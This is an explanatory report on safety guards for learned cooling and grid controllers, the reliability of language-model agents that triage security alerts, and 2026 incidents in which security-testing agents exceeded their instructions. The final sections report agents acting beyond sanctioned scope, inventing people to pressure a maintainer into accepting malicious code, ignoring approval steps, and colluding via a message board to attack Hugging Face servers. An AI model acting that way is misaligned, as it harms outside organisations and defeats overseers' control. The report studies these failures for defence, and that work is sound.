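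The researchers found the fault with what they call unit tests. They took a recorded situation, changed one setting and compared the change in the forecast with the change they expected from cooling engineers' knowledge and past data. For example, they knew that running two chillers at low load uses more energy than running one. A few dozen such relationships became the main test for deciding whether to install a new model. To pass it, the team cut the inputs from 176 readings to 50 and trained only on data from periods when BCOOLER was in control, although the conventional rules had produced about ten times as much data. Some changes improved the unit test results but increased the ordinary forecast error.

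Running these tests did not require understanding the networks, so the tests offer a partial way around opacity. However, they cover only relationships that an expert already knows and has thought to check.

BCOOLER had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the plant's readings. Software can enforce the limits on actions by never sending a forbidden setting. Luo and colleagues found it impossible to guarantee that the readings would stay within their limits, because a temperature half an hour from now also depends on the weather and the people in the building. In one of the trials, BCOOLER met the limits on readings about as often as the conventional rules did, and some limits were too tight for either to meet.

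The conventional rules also served as the fallback, taking over automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or if conflicting limits left it with no permitted action. Either team could also switch BCOOLER off. Only a person at Trane could switch it back on, so a faulty controller could not resume by itself.

### Learned controllers on simulated grids

When a line in a power grid carries too much current, protection equipment disconnects it, and its power shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn. Such a cascading failure can spread quickly. Since 2019, researchers have run competitions called "Learning to Run a Power Network", in which programs try to prevent these failures on a simulated grid.

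In the first competition, each program had to run a grid for several simulated days in five-minute steps. A cascading failure reduced its score for that scenario to zero, however well it had done until then, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019). The seven best entries used a mix of RL, other machine learning, expert rules and searches through possible actions, so their success is not evidence for RL alone.

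*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) describes a later contest on IEEE 118, a standard artificial test network. The programs could change how lines connected to one another, which cost little, or change the output of power stations, which cost more. They could not act too often on the same equipment. After each action, a simulator calculated the new power flows.

A third contest also required programs to warn a human operator of trouble ahead. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) reports that the two best programs each kept the grid running in 16 of 24 test scenarios. Each failed in eight scenarios, and seven of these were the same for both. About three would have been the same by chance. One program would therefore have made a poor backup for the other. They probably shared so many failures because some scenarios were hard for both.

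One of the programs predicted 63% of its failures and the other 50%, so operators would have had no warning of three or four of the eight blackouts. The successful warnings came three to seven steps before the failure, which would give an operator 15 to 35 minutes if each step lasted five minutes, as in the first contest.

The 2022 contest added many renewable sources and several batteries. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) describes a sample program the organisers built for it and reports that random mixtures of RL agents were a promising way to improve that program. Agents also did better after training on well-chosen scenarios, and the organisers were still running experiments to understand why.

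Programs in the IEEE 118 contest had access to the complete state of the grid at every step, so their scores don't show how they would respond to false measurements. Suppose a line carries 105% of its rated current but a faulty meter shows 80%. A program that reroutes power only when readings approach 100% would do nothing, and one that shifts power to lines with spare capacity might send more down the overloaded line.

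Bad readings were common in the building trials, where Luo and colleagues found missing data, impossible values, sudden jumps and sensors stuck at one number. Automatic checks caught many of these during live operation, but the team discovered others only by watching BCOOLER's performance closely or after it had lost control of the plant. Tests on perfect data do not show how a grid controller would handle such faults.

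### What AI does in grid control rooms

Most of the tools that grid operators have installed are for forecasting and detection. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electricity load, describes two machine-learning tools in use. They forecast the charge in the grid's batteries and the demand of large flexible consumers up to a week ahead. A tool to detect errors in market prices was still in development. Under the existing rule-based checks, some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. The report mentions reinforcement learning only as a possible future use.

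ERCOT attributes slow adoption partly to the difficulty of interpreting and explaining the models. It also cites incomplete and inconsistent data and having few staff trained in machine learning.

Grid operators use AI to monitor transmission lines, isolate faults and predict changes in supply and demand, according to *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory. Of these uses, isolating faults is the closest to control because it can involve opening switches. Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the sector. They suggest that high-consequence actions, such as autonomous protection of equipment, may need a fallback and a way to operate manually, much as CISA and its partner agencies advise.

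More ambitious projects are at an earlier stage. In January 2026, RTO Insider's *artificial intelligence (AI)* page reported that MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, had announced plans to use Microsoft's AI technologies to operate its markets and plan its system. Running an electricity market is a different task from switching lines. Auditors in New York have warned of a "growing dependency" on AI among utilities, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

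The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the continent's grids. NERC-certified operators make the decisions in the control room. NERC's security standards also restrict cloud computing, and ERCOT thinks some of their definitions may need to change before grid operators can properly move protected systems to the cloud. That restriction would affect a controller like Google's, which calculates its actions in the cloud.

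NERC's most urgent AI-related warning concerns data centres' use of electricity, not AI control of the grid. In May 2026, it issued its highest level of alert about large computing loads, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*. NERC had examined about 33,300 megawatts of operating data-centre load, and for 77% of it, grid modelling tools could not predict how the sites would behave during a disturbance. This also affects anyone who wants to build a learned controller for the grid, because they would train and check it with grid models that have this gap.

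### A guard for a cooling setpoint

Suppose a learned controller sets the temperature of the chilled water that cools a server room, and the room must never exceed 27°C. The conventional rules keep the water at 8°C. Warmer water saves energy, so the controller will often propose a higher setpoint. Every five minutes, a guard makes two checks:

1. Rate limit: the setpoint may rise by no more than 1°C in one step.
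2. Temperature limit: the predicted peak in room temperature over the next 15 minutes, plus a margin of 1°C, must not exceed 27°C.

The guard predicts the peak with a simple formula that engineers have fitted to the plant:

predicted peak = current room temperature + 0.8 × change in setpoint

If a proposal passes both checks, the guard sends it to the plant. Otherwise the conventional rules take over and return the water to 8°C. These are three possible proposals:

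| Room now | Proposed setpoint | Predicted peak | Peak plus margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.5°C | 8°C to 9°C | 25.3°C | 26.3°C | Accept |
| 23.0°C | 8°C to 10°C | 24.6°C | 25.6°C | Fall back, because the rise is too fast |
| 25.3°C | 9°C to 10°C | 26.1°C | 27.1°C | Fall back, because the room could get too hot |

The margin allows for errors in both the formula and the thermometer. If the real peak is never more than 1°C above the predicted one, the room will stay at or below 27°C for 15 minutes after the guard accepts any proposal. This guarantee does not depend on how the controller arrived at its proposal, so it still holds after the network is retrained.

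BCOOLER's internal filter is weaker than this, because the same networks that select an action also forecast whether it will break a limit. An error in the networks could therefore affect both the choice of action and the forecast used to check it. The building management system applied separate safety checks and could alter an action before passing it to the equipment.

The guarantee also depends on how well the fallback works. If a heatwave or a broken chiller has left the plant unable to cool the room, returning the water setpoint to 8°C will not help. The rate limit in the example applies only to increases, because a limit on decreases could delay emergency cooling. The speed of Google's smooth transfer is also a compromise, since a sudden change can strain equipment and a slow one can let the temperature rise.

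A larger margin makes the room safer but wastes energy. With a margin of 2°C, the guard would reject even the first proposal in the table, because 25.3 + 2 is 27.3, which is over the limit. Luo and colleagues had to loosen some of BCOOLER's limits after finding that those limits blocked actions already taken under the conventional rules.

### How an unsafe action can pass the guard

A faulty sensor can defeat the guard even when the controller makes no error. Suppose the thermometer reads 2°C too low, so a room at 26.5°C appears to be 24.5°C. The guard accepts the first proposal in the table, and the real temperature rises to 27.3°C. Continuous monitoring would not raise an alarm if it used the same thermometer.

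A faulty sensor could have gone unnoticed in BCOOLER's trials. The sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F (8.3°C), which produced a reading of 45°F on the pipe. Luo and colleagues count this as a useful correction for a sensor that had drifted, which is right if the pipe sensor was accurate. If the pipe sensor was reading low, the water was at 47°F, 2°F over the limit, and every check that relied on that sensor would still have passed. A guard can compare two sensors and fall back when they disagree, but this will not help if both drift in the same direction.

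The guard's formula can also be wrong. Suppose engineers fitted it with every pump working, but one has since failed, so the room warms by an extra 1.5°C in 15 minutes. With the room at 25.2°C, the guard predicts that raising the setpoint by one degree will produce a peak of 26.0°C. It accepts the change because the predicted peak plus the 1°C margin is exactly the 27°C limit, but the real peak is 27.5°C. Slower changes can also make the formula inaccurate. Mineral scale and dirt reduce a chiller's capacity over months or years, and cleaning restores it at once. The guard therefore has its own operating domain, and engineers need to recheck its formula whenever the plant changes.

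Actions that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. Suppose three identical power lines run side by side, each carrying 50 megawatts and able to carry 80. One controller proposes to disconnect the first line for maintenance. Its guard calculates that the other two would carry 75 megawatts each, and accepts. At the same moment, a second controller proposes to disconnect the second line, and its guard accepts after making the same calculation. Although both guards work correctly, both lines are disconnected and the third has to carry all 150 megawatts.

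To prevent this, both controllers would have to submit their actions to one guard that checks the combined result. On a real grid, that guard would have to calculate the flows on thousands of lines, and repeat the calculation for possible equipment failures, before conditions changed. ERCOT already limits the range of such studies it runs in real time because they take so much computing. ERCOT suggests machine learning could speed them up, but a guard that relied on a learned model for its calculations would no longer be simple to verify.

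## Language-model agents that handle security alerts

An AI agent that handles security alerts chooses what evidence to look for, whereas a detector classifies whatever input it receives. The agent searches logs, works out what probably happened and decides whether an analyst should see the case. Security operations centres (SOCs) want such agents because analysts at a large centre face tens of thousands of alerts a day, most of them harmless. But two runs of the same agent on the same alert can find different evidence and reach different verdicts.

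### One alert, step by step

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) includes an agent's working for a harmless alert about a successful login to a mailbox from inside the organisation's network.

The agent first collected logs, for which it had to choose what to search for and over what period. It found seven successful logins to the account within three minutes. A run with a narrower time window might have found only one. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, limited this variation by giving the model ready-made database queries and fixing the time window in code. The model could still choose which queries to run, write one of its own and pick the keywords for a text search.

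The model then proposed, with a stated confidence of 95%, that the alert was a real attack, because the logins were too close together for a person. A second model, which was given the evidence but not the first one's reasoning, objected that a mail program that keeps reconnecting would leave the same records. An agent with only one model might settle on the attack in one run and the mail program in another, and each run would then interpret later evidence based on the explanation it had settled on.

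The agent then had to classify the alert. A third model compared the two arguments and correctly dismissed the alert. Some agents can answer "uncertain" or request another round of searching, so one run may stop where another continues.

Finally, an agent acts on its verdict by closing the alert, passing it to an analyst, recommending a password reset or isolating a machine from the network. If this agent had acted on its first hypothesis, passing the alert on would have taken a few minutes of an analyst's time, but isolating the machine would have stopped someone's work. None of the alert studies discussed here let an agent isolate a machine, so their error rates cover only verdicts and reports.

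The longer an investigation runs, the less likely two runs are to match at every step. *Agentic Security* (2026), which covers agents that test systems through authorised attacks, gives an upper limit of κ^L on the chance of a full match. L is the number of decisions the model makes by sampling, and κ is the highest probability that any one of them comes out the same way twice. If κ is 0.95 and there are 20 decisions, the limit is about 36%. Raising κ to 0.98 increases the limit to 67%, while leaving κ at 0.95 and handing 15 of the decisions to ordinary code increases it to 77%. Two runs can take different routes to the same verdict, so verdicts should agree more often than full runs match.

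### Why the same request can get different answers

The random choice of each token (a word or piece of a word) in an LLM's response depends on a setting called the temperature, T. The model gives every possible token a score, and the temperature controls how strongly the probabilities favour the highest one. For a token with score s(i), the probability is:

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / the sum of exp(s(j)/T) over all tokens j

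If the only candidate tokens are "malicious", with a score of 2, and "benign", with a score of 1, the model picks "malicious" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and more than 99% of the time at 0.2. At zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing at random, so one would expect identical answers.

In practice, they still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240.

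A model server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects how its chips divide up long sums. The order of addition therefore depends on how busy the service is. The server would give the same output for an identical batch, but a customer cannot see or control what else is in the batch. The resulting differences in the sums are tiny, but they can decide which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first, and the model builds the rest of its response on that choice.

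To measure the effect, the laboratory asked a model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the 103rd token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, but a similar difference in a log query could change what evidence an agent finds.

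The laboratory then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. SGLang, an open-source program for running models, has since added a repeatable mode that builds on this work, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). A SOC that runs its own model can use such a mode, but a customer of a hosted service depends on the supplier to offer one.

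*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also alter a model's responses. The effect is especially large in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, because a small rounding difference early on can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

A repeatable model would let investigators replay a decision from stored inputs. The agent as a whole would still not be repeatable in live use, because new log entries arrive between runs.

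### How often verdicts change

Eilertsen and colleagues gave four small models the same two cases 100 times each. Each case consisted of an invented alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour" and half an hour of web server logs. The logs recorded an attack that included hundreds of failed logins in one case and ordinary activity in the other. These are the percentages of runs that ended in each verdict.

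| Model | Attack: malicious / benign / uncertain | Harmless: malicious / benign / uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94 / 0 / 6 | 1 / 89 / 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81 / 4 / 15 | 0 / 52 / 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95 / 3 / 2 | 1 / 85 / 14 |

Two Gemma runs on the harmless case would agree only about half the time (0.52² + 0.48²). But consistency alone does not make an agent useful. GPT-5-mini was perfectly consistent, but it never cleared the harmless case, so it would have left every such alert for an analyst.

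Investigating helped the models recognise the attack. None of 400 runs did so when the researchers gave the models only the alert and a summary of the logs. But the experiment covered only one attack, and the researchers chose the models partly because they were cheap to run, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often verdicts would change in a working security operations centre.

Studies of a related task, scanning program code for flaws, have repeated runs on larger samples. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes an agent that judged each of 8,115 possible flaws ten times. It gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 93.1% of them, and switched between "buggy" and "false positive" on 6.3%. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from the security company Snyk, ran each scan five times. Of the flaws that both the LLMs and Snyk's own tool reported, 85% appeared in all five runs. Of those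 that only the LLMs reported, 14% appeared in all five runs and half appeared in just one. Some of the LLM-only reports may be real flaws that Snyk's tool missed, but a developer's list of problems to check would still depend heavily on which run produced it.

### What agents miss when they must find the evidence

Test scores depend on how much an agent has to search for evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested whether LLMs could tell real alerts from false ones, and supplied the relevant network recording with each alert. On one set of 100 alerts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 96% accurate and GPT-4o-mini was 75% accurate. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 51.4% on 35 alerts from CIC-IDS-2017, the dataset whose shortcuts had misled the intrusion detectors that Jacobs and colleagues examined. It mainly erred by treating harmless alerts as attacks.

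Tsegai and colleagues set a harder task. They replayed four days of recorded logs through a live monitoring system and took a sample of 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. For each case, the agent received only the alert itself and had to search for any other information. The researchers ran five common agent designs, all using the model GPT-4.1, once each on the whole sample. The table also includes their own design, AIDA.

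| Design | How it works | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | A few searches, then a verdict | 91 (40.4%) |
| ReAct | Each result guides the next search | 116 (51.6%), calculated from other totals |
| Self-Consistency | Majority of three ReAct investigations | 122 (54.2%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then reviews its own verdict | 115 (51.1%), calculated from other totals |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then answers its own checking questions | 158 (70.2%) |
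| AIDA | Separate models propose, challenge and decide | 7 (3.1%) |

Empty searches accounted for many of the misses. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result shows only that one search found nothing, but the agents tended to treat it as a sign that the alert was harmless.

Asking a model to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate overall. During its review, Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but overturned 79 right ones, while Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and overturned 132. Self-Refine made most of its changes without any new evidence. Four of the five designs also found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before passing one on, although people may never look at a dismissed alert again.

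AIDA separates the roles, as in the mailbox example. It also requires more evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. It sent 18.4% of the alerts to analysts, about the same share as came from the attack. Attacks are much rarer in practice than in this sample, so a larger share of the escalated alerts would be false.

The separate roles may not be the main reason AIDA missed so few attacks. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the researchers tested the investigating model without the challenger and the judge. It caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full system, while processing less than a fifth as much text. The researchers had instructed the investigator not to treat an alert as harmless just because evidence was missing, which may explain much of the improvement in catching attacks. Adding the challenger and the judge mainly reduced false alarms, from five to one.

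The test also has a weakness, because its scores mostly measure how well the agents recognise one kind of web scanning. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Anyone who knew this could escalate every alert from those two rules and catch 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA did. The agents did not know this, so their scores are genuine. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that came from other activity, but in a second scenario with more varied attacks it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts without any change to its instructions.

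### When repeating an investigation helps

Suppose an agent gives the wrong verdict on 5% of alerts. An operator could run it three times on each alert and take the majority verdict. If errors are independent between runs, the majority is wrong only when two or three runs are wrong:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%

If the agent gets the same 5% of alerts wrong every time, repetition leaves the error rate at 5%. A mixture of repeated and random errors gives a rate in between. If the agent always fails on 2.5% of alerts and makes enough random errors on the others to bring the total to 5%, the majority answer will be wrong on about 2.7% of alerts.

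Voting also increases errors on any alert that the agent gets wrong more than half the time. In Tsegai and colleagues' test, a single ReAct investigation missed 51.6% of the attack alerts, and a majority vote of three missed 54.2%. These results do not show whether the errors were independent. With a single-run miss rate so close to half, independent errors would have produced a similar result, about 52.4%, and the voting runs also used a higher temperature (0.7 rather than 0.2).

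Combining different designs did help, though their errors overlapped. All five standard designs missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts, whereas about nine would have been missed by all five if their errors had been independent. In three of the 225, the log line was identical to one from harmless activity apart from details such as the time, so no design could have distinguished the two using that line alone. An operator who escalated an alert whenever any design flagged it would have missed 26 attack alerts rather than 91, but would also have sent analysts 143 harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much more harm a missed attack does than a wasted investigation.

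### Has reliability risen with capability?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured whether better models also make more reliable agents. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined 12 metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
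| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines both |
| Safety | How often the agent stays within stated rules, and how serious its violations are |

"Predictability" here means only the agent's ability to forecast its own success, which is narrower than the term's meaning in the rest of this subject. An operator may also need to forecast which harmful action a failing agent will take.

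Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 on a task if all five runs succeed or all five fail. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The metric depends partly on accuracy, since an agent that succeeds in 99% of all runs cannot score below about 0.96.

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing accuracy under changed conditions by normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They left safety out of this score because an average could hide the 1% of cases in which an otherwise well-behaved agent causes a catastrophe.

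The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 research questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 simulated airline customer-service cases from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where that setting was available. In further tests, they reworded the instructions, changed data formats and introduced faults into a fifth of the tool calls.

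Overall reliability rose only slightly over those two years, though accuracy improved substantially. The gains were moderate on the airline cases and close to zero on GAIA. Newer models were better at matching their confidence to their success rate and broke fewer rules. Consistency hardly improved, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled failing tools well, but many were still sensitive to rewording.

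Neither benchmark involves security work, and the researchers tried only one agent design for each, so the results do not give an error rate for a SOC. They are still a reason for operators not to assume that a more capable model will also be more consistent, and operators could easily apply the test protocol to a set of stored alerts.

### Measured gains in working SOCs

Speed is the clearest advantage. For each alert, AIDA took 12.7 seconds on average and cost about 11 cents. Even an agent that only gathers evidence could save a lot of work, because analysts spend much of their shift copying details from one system to another.

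Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built a language-model agent for a large university's security operations centre. The agent queried the logs, looked up suspicious addresses and drafted a report. Two of the researchers worked at the centre as analysts during the 14-month study, and other analysts could use the agent on real alerts for the last four months. Analysts reused its output in more than 90% of the cases where they ran it, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time on each ticket.

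These results may overstate the agent's benefits. Use was voluntary, the heaviest users were probably those it suited best, and the time savings are based on analysts' own estimates of how long manual work took. Reusing a report also does not prove that its verdict was right. The results are still valuable because they come from live work. Banstola and colleagues found that adoption depended heavily on whether analysts could easily verify the output. They made the agent present evidence in the same form as a manual report and attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, so analysts could check the facts it relied on even though the model remained opaque.

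Other studies point to smaller savings and to differences between users. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which analysts worked 22–26% faster with an LLM, though experts were about 26% slower on one response task. It also cites data from live operations that linked LLM assistance to a fall of about 30% in the average time to resolve an incident. Banstola and colleagues describe research by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. The LLM's own summaries often left out critical details or introduced errors, but summaries that analysts wrote with its help could save effort and improve readability.

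The evidence for using agents as assistants is therefore stronger than the evidence for letting them close alerts alone.

### Changes the operator does not control

An agent that passed its tests can behave differently a month later because the supplier has updated or retired the underlying model. A change of model can greatly affect performance. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with five openly available models, using the same 300 alerts and instructions, and the F1 score ranged from 0.098 with Llama 3.1 8B to 0.952 with Qwen3.5 9B. Larger models did not always perform better, as GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.717.

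The models also made different kinds of errors. Gemma4 31B caught every attack alert but also escalated about 31 harmless ones, while GPT-OSS 120B missed 39% of the attack alerts. An operator who switched from Gemma4 31B to GPT-OSS 120B would see fewer false alarms and might mistake that for an improvement.

Operators can reduce this risk by choosing a dated version of a model, as Tsegai and colleagues did with GPT-4.1. This avoids unannounced updates, but the supplier can still withdraw the version or move it to different hardware. Running the model locally gives operators more control. Banstola and colleagues did so mainly to keep sensitive data inside the university, but it also meant that no supplier could change the model or switch it off. However, the SOC then has to maintain the hardware and can use only models whose developers allow local use.

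A supplier may also suspend a service with little warning. Analysts could not review thousands of alerts a day by hand, so manual review is a realistic fallback only if the SOC has decided beforehand which alerts they will read first.

Safeguards against misuse can also hinder defenders. A model might refuse to explain a malicious script found on a server, because doing so may look much like helping someone to write one. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate noted that OpenAI had deliberately left such safeguards off for a test of its models' maximum cyber capability, and that the test did not reflect normal deployment. Such a test does not show how often the deployed model will refuse legitimate work, so a SOC has to measure refusals on its own cases, with the safeguards on. Its software should also send an analyst any alert that triggers a refusal, because treating a missing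 answer as reassuring would repeat the agents' mistake with empty searches.

### Australia's advice of July 2026

The directorate was responding to a test in which OpenAI's models went beyond their assigned environment and got into another company's systems. It still described agents as a potential "force multiplier" for cyber defenders and encouraged organisations to keep adopting them. It advised starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and giving agents more autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature.

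The directorate also recommended giving agents the fewest permissions they need, requiring human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, and logging and monitoring what agents do. It said staff should be able to halt an agent and, where necessary, reverse its actions. The university's agent already had read-only tools, so a bad run could waste time but not alter the systems it searched. Read-only access also limits the damage from prompt injection, which the directorate lists as a risk. In this attack, someone plants text that a model may treat as an instruction. Logs can contain such text, and it could still lead a read-only agent to the wrong verdict.

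The advice sets no thresholds for how accurate or consistent an agent must be before it gains more autonomy, so each operator has to choose its own. Operators must also decide which actions count as high-impact. Isolating a machine clearly does, though staff can usually reverse it within minutes. Closing an alert can also have a high impact, because a wrongly closed alert can leave an intruder undisturbed, with no visible action for anyone to reverse. An operator might well let an agent close alerts without approval, because doing so changes nothing on the network.

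## Security-testing agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026

The alert-handling agents in those studies could search logs and write reports, but they could not attack anything. Security-testing agents need far more freedom because they have to try to break into systems. Developers and governments run these tests to find out what an attacker could do with a model, so they switch off some of its usual safeguards. In July 2026, agents in two tests went beyond their assignments and targeted outside organisations. Neither team of testers had predicted this. One of the tests prompted the Australian advice described above.

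### The UK institute's 122 runs

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven different models tried to break into a simulated network, for example to find a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity. According to OpenAI, whose model GPT-5.6 Sol was in the test, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. The instructions did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet.

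In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it warned that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people's vigilance, because no technical barrier would have reliably stopped the agent.

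Nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself, but AISI's general security monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, three days after it began. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

The task was hard, and a mistake in some of the prompts implied that it had no permitted solution. AISI thinks this pushed agents towards less acceptable methods. It can't be the whole explanation, because some agents exceeded their limits even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. AISI also couldn't establish how far the agents had distinguished real people from characters in a fictional exercise.

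### What 10 out of 122 means

Unsanctioned actions occurred in 8.2% of the runs. If the runs were independent, the Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval for the underlying rate:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (10/122), n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. The interval is about 4.5% to 14.4%. The same calculation for each model gives very different results. AISI published the number of runs for two of the models, and the other counts follow by subtraction.

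| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

The overall figure therefore describes no particular model. It would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often.

The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. If this overlap made the 122 runs only as informative as 61 independent ones, the overall interval would widen to about 3.6–17.8%.

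The 8.2% rate comes from agents that AISI had told to attack, with open internet access and their classifiers removed. Nobody can buy the models in that configuration, so the figure is not a failure rate for products on sale. An agent that sorts alerts with read-only tools has a different task and fewer ways to do harm. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings. Even a much lower rate could matter to a large operator, though. At 0.08%, about a hundredth of the observed rate, an organisation running 10,000 investigations a day would expect eight of them to include an unsanctioned action.

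The rate also depends heavily on the test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that in AISI's other cyber evaluations, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted out-of-scope or prohibited actions in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. OpenAI's model had the higher rate in these evaluations but the lower one in the July incident, although the two comparisons involved different Anthropic models and AISI may not have counted the same kinds of action in both.

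### Conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra

Independent evaluators have tested GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model than GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people install. Astra also created fake identities, and it sometimes asked for permission and then carried on without human approval. An approval step therefore needs software outside the model that blocks the action until a person responds.

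OpenAI reports that in its own tests, the newer model, Astra, stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. One test used a decoy version of ExploitGym, the benchmark involved in the Hugging Face incident, to check whether models exceed their scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.2% without its production safeguards and Astra scored 0.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

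Both sets of results could be correct. OpenAI built the decoy test in response to the Hugging Face incident and has been training its models to stop when a task is impossible. A model could learn to behave well in that situation without behaving well in others. A score of 0.0% on the decoy test is therefore weak evidence that Astra will stay within its scope on other tasks.

### The Hugging Face incident

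Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks requires an agent to exploit a specified flaw in a program to obtain a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in an isolated environment without open internet access. The instructions clearly limited the agent to the specified flaw.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw does not provide a way into the program. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

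The agents exploited weaknesses in a shared internal service to exchange messages and reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and copied four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

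OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were at most a few per cent of the total. But at the peak, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board were taking part. Testing agents in isolation would have given little warning of this, because the agents passed discoveries and assignments to one another. The message board was a common cause of their failures, whereas the formula for AISI's runs assumes that each run succeeds or fails independently.

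### When OpenAI and Hugging Face noticed

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or its significance |
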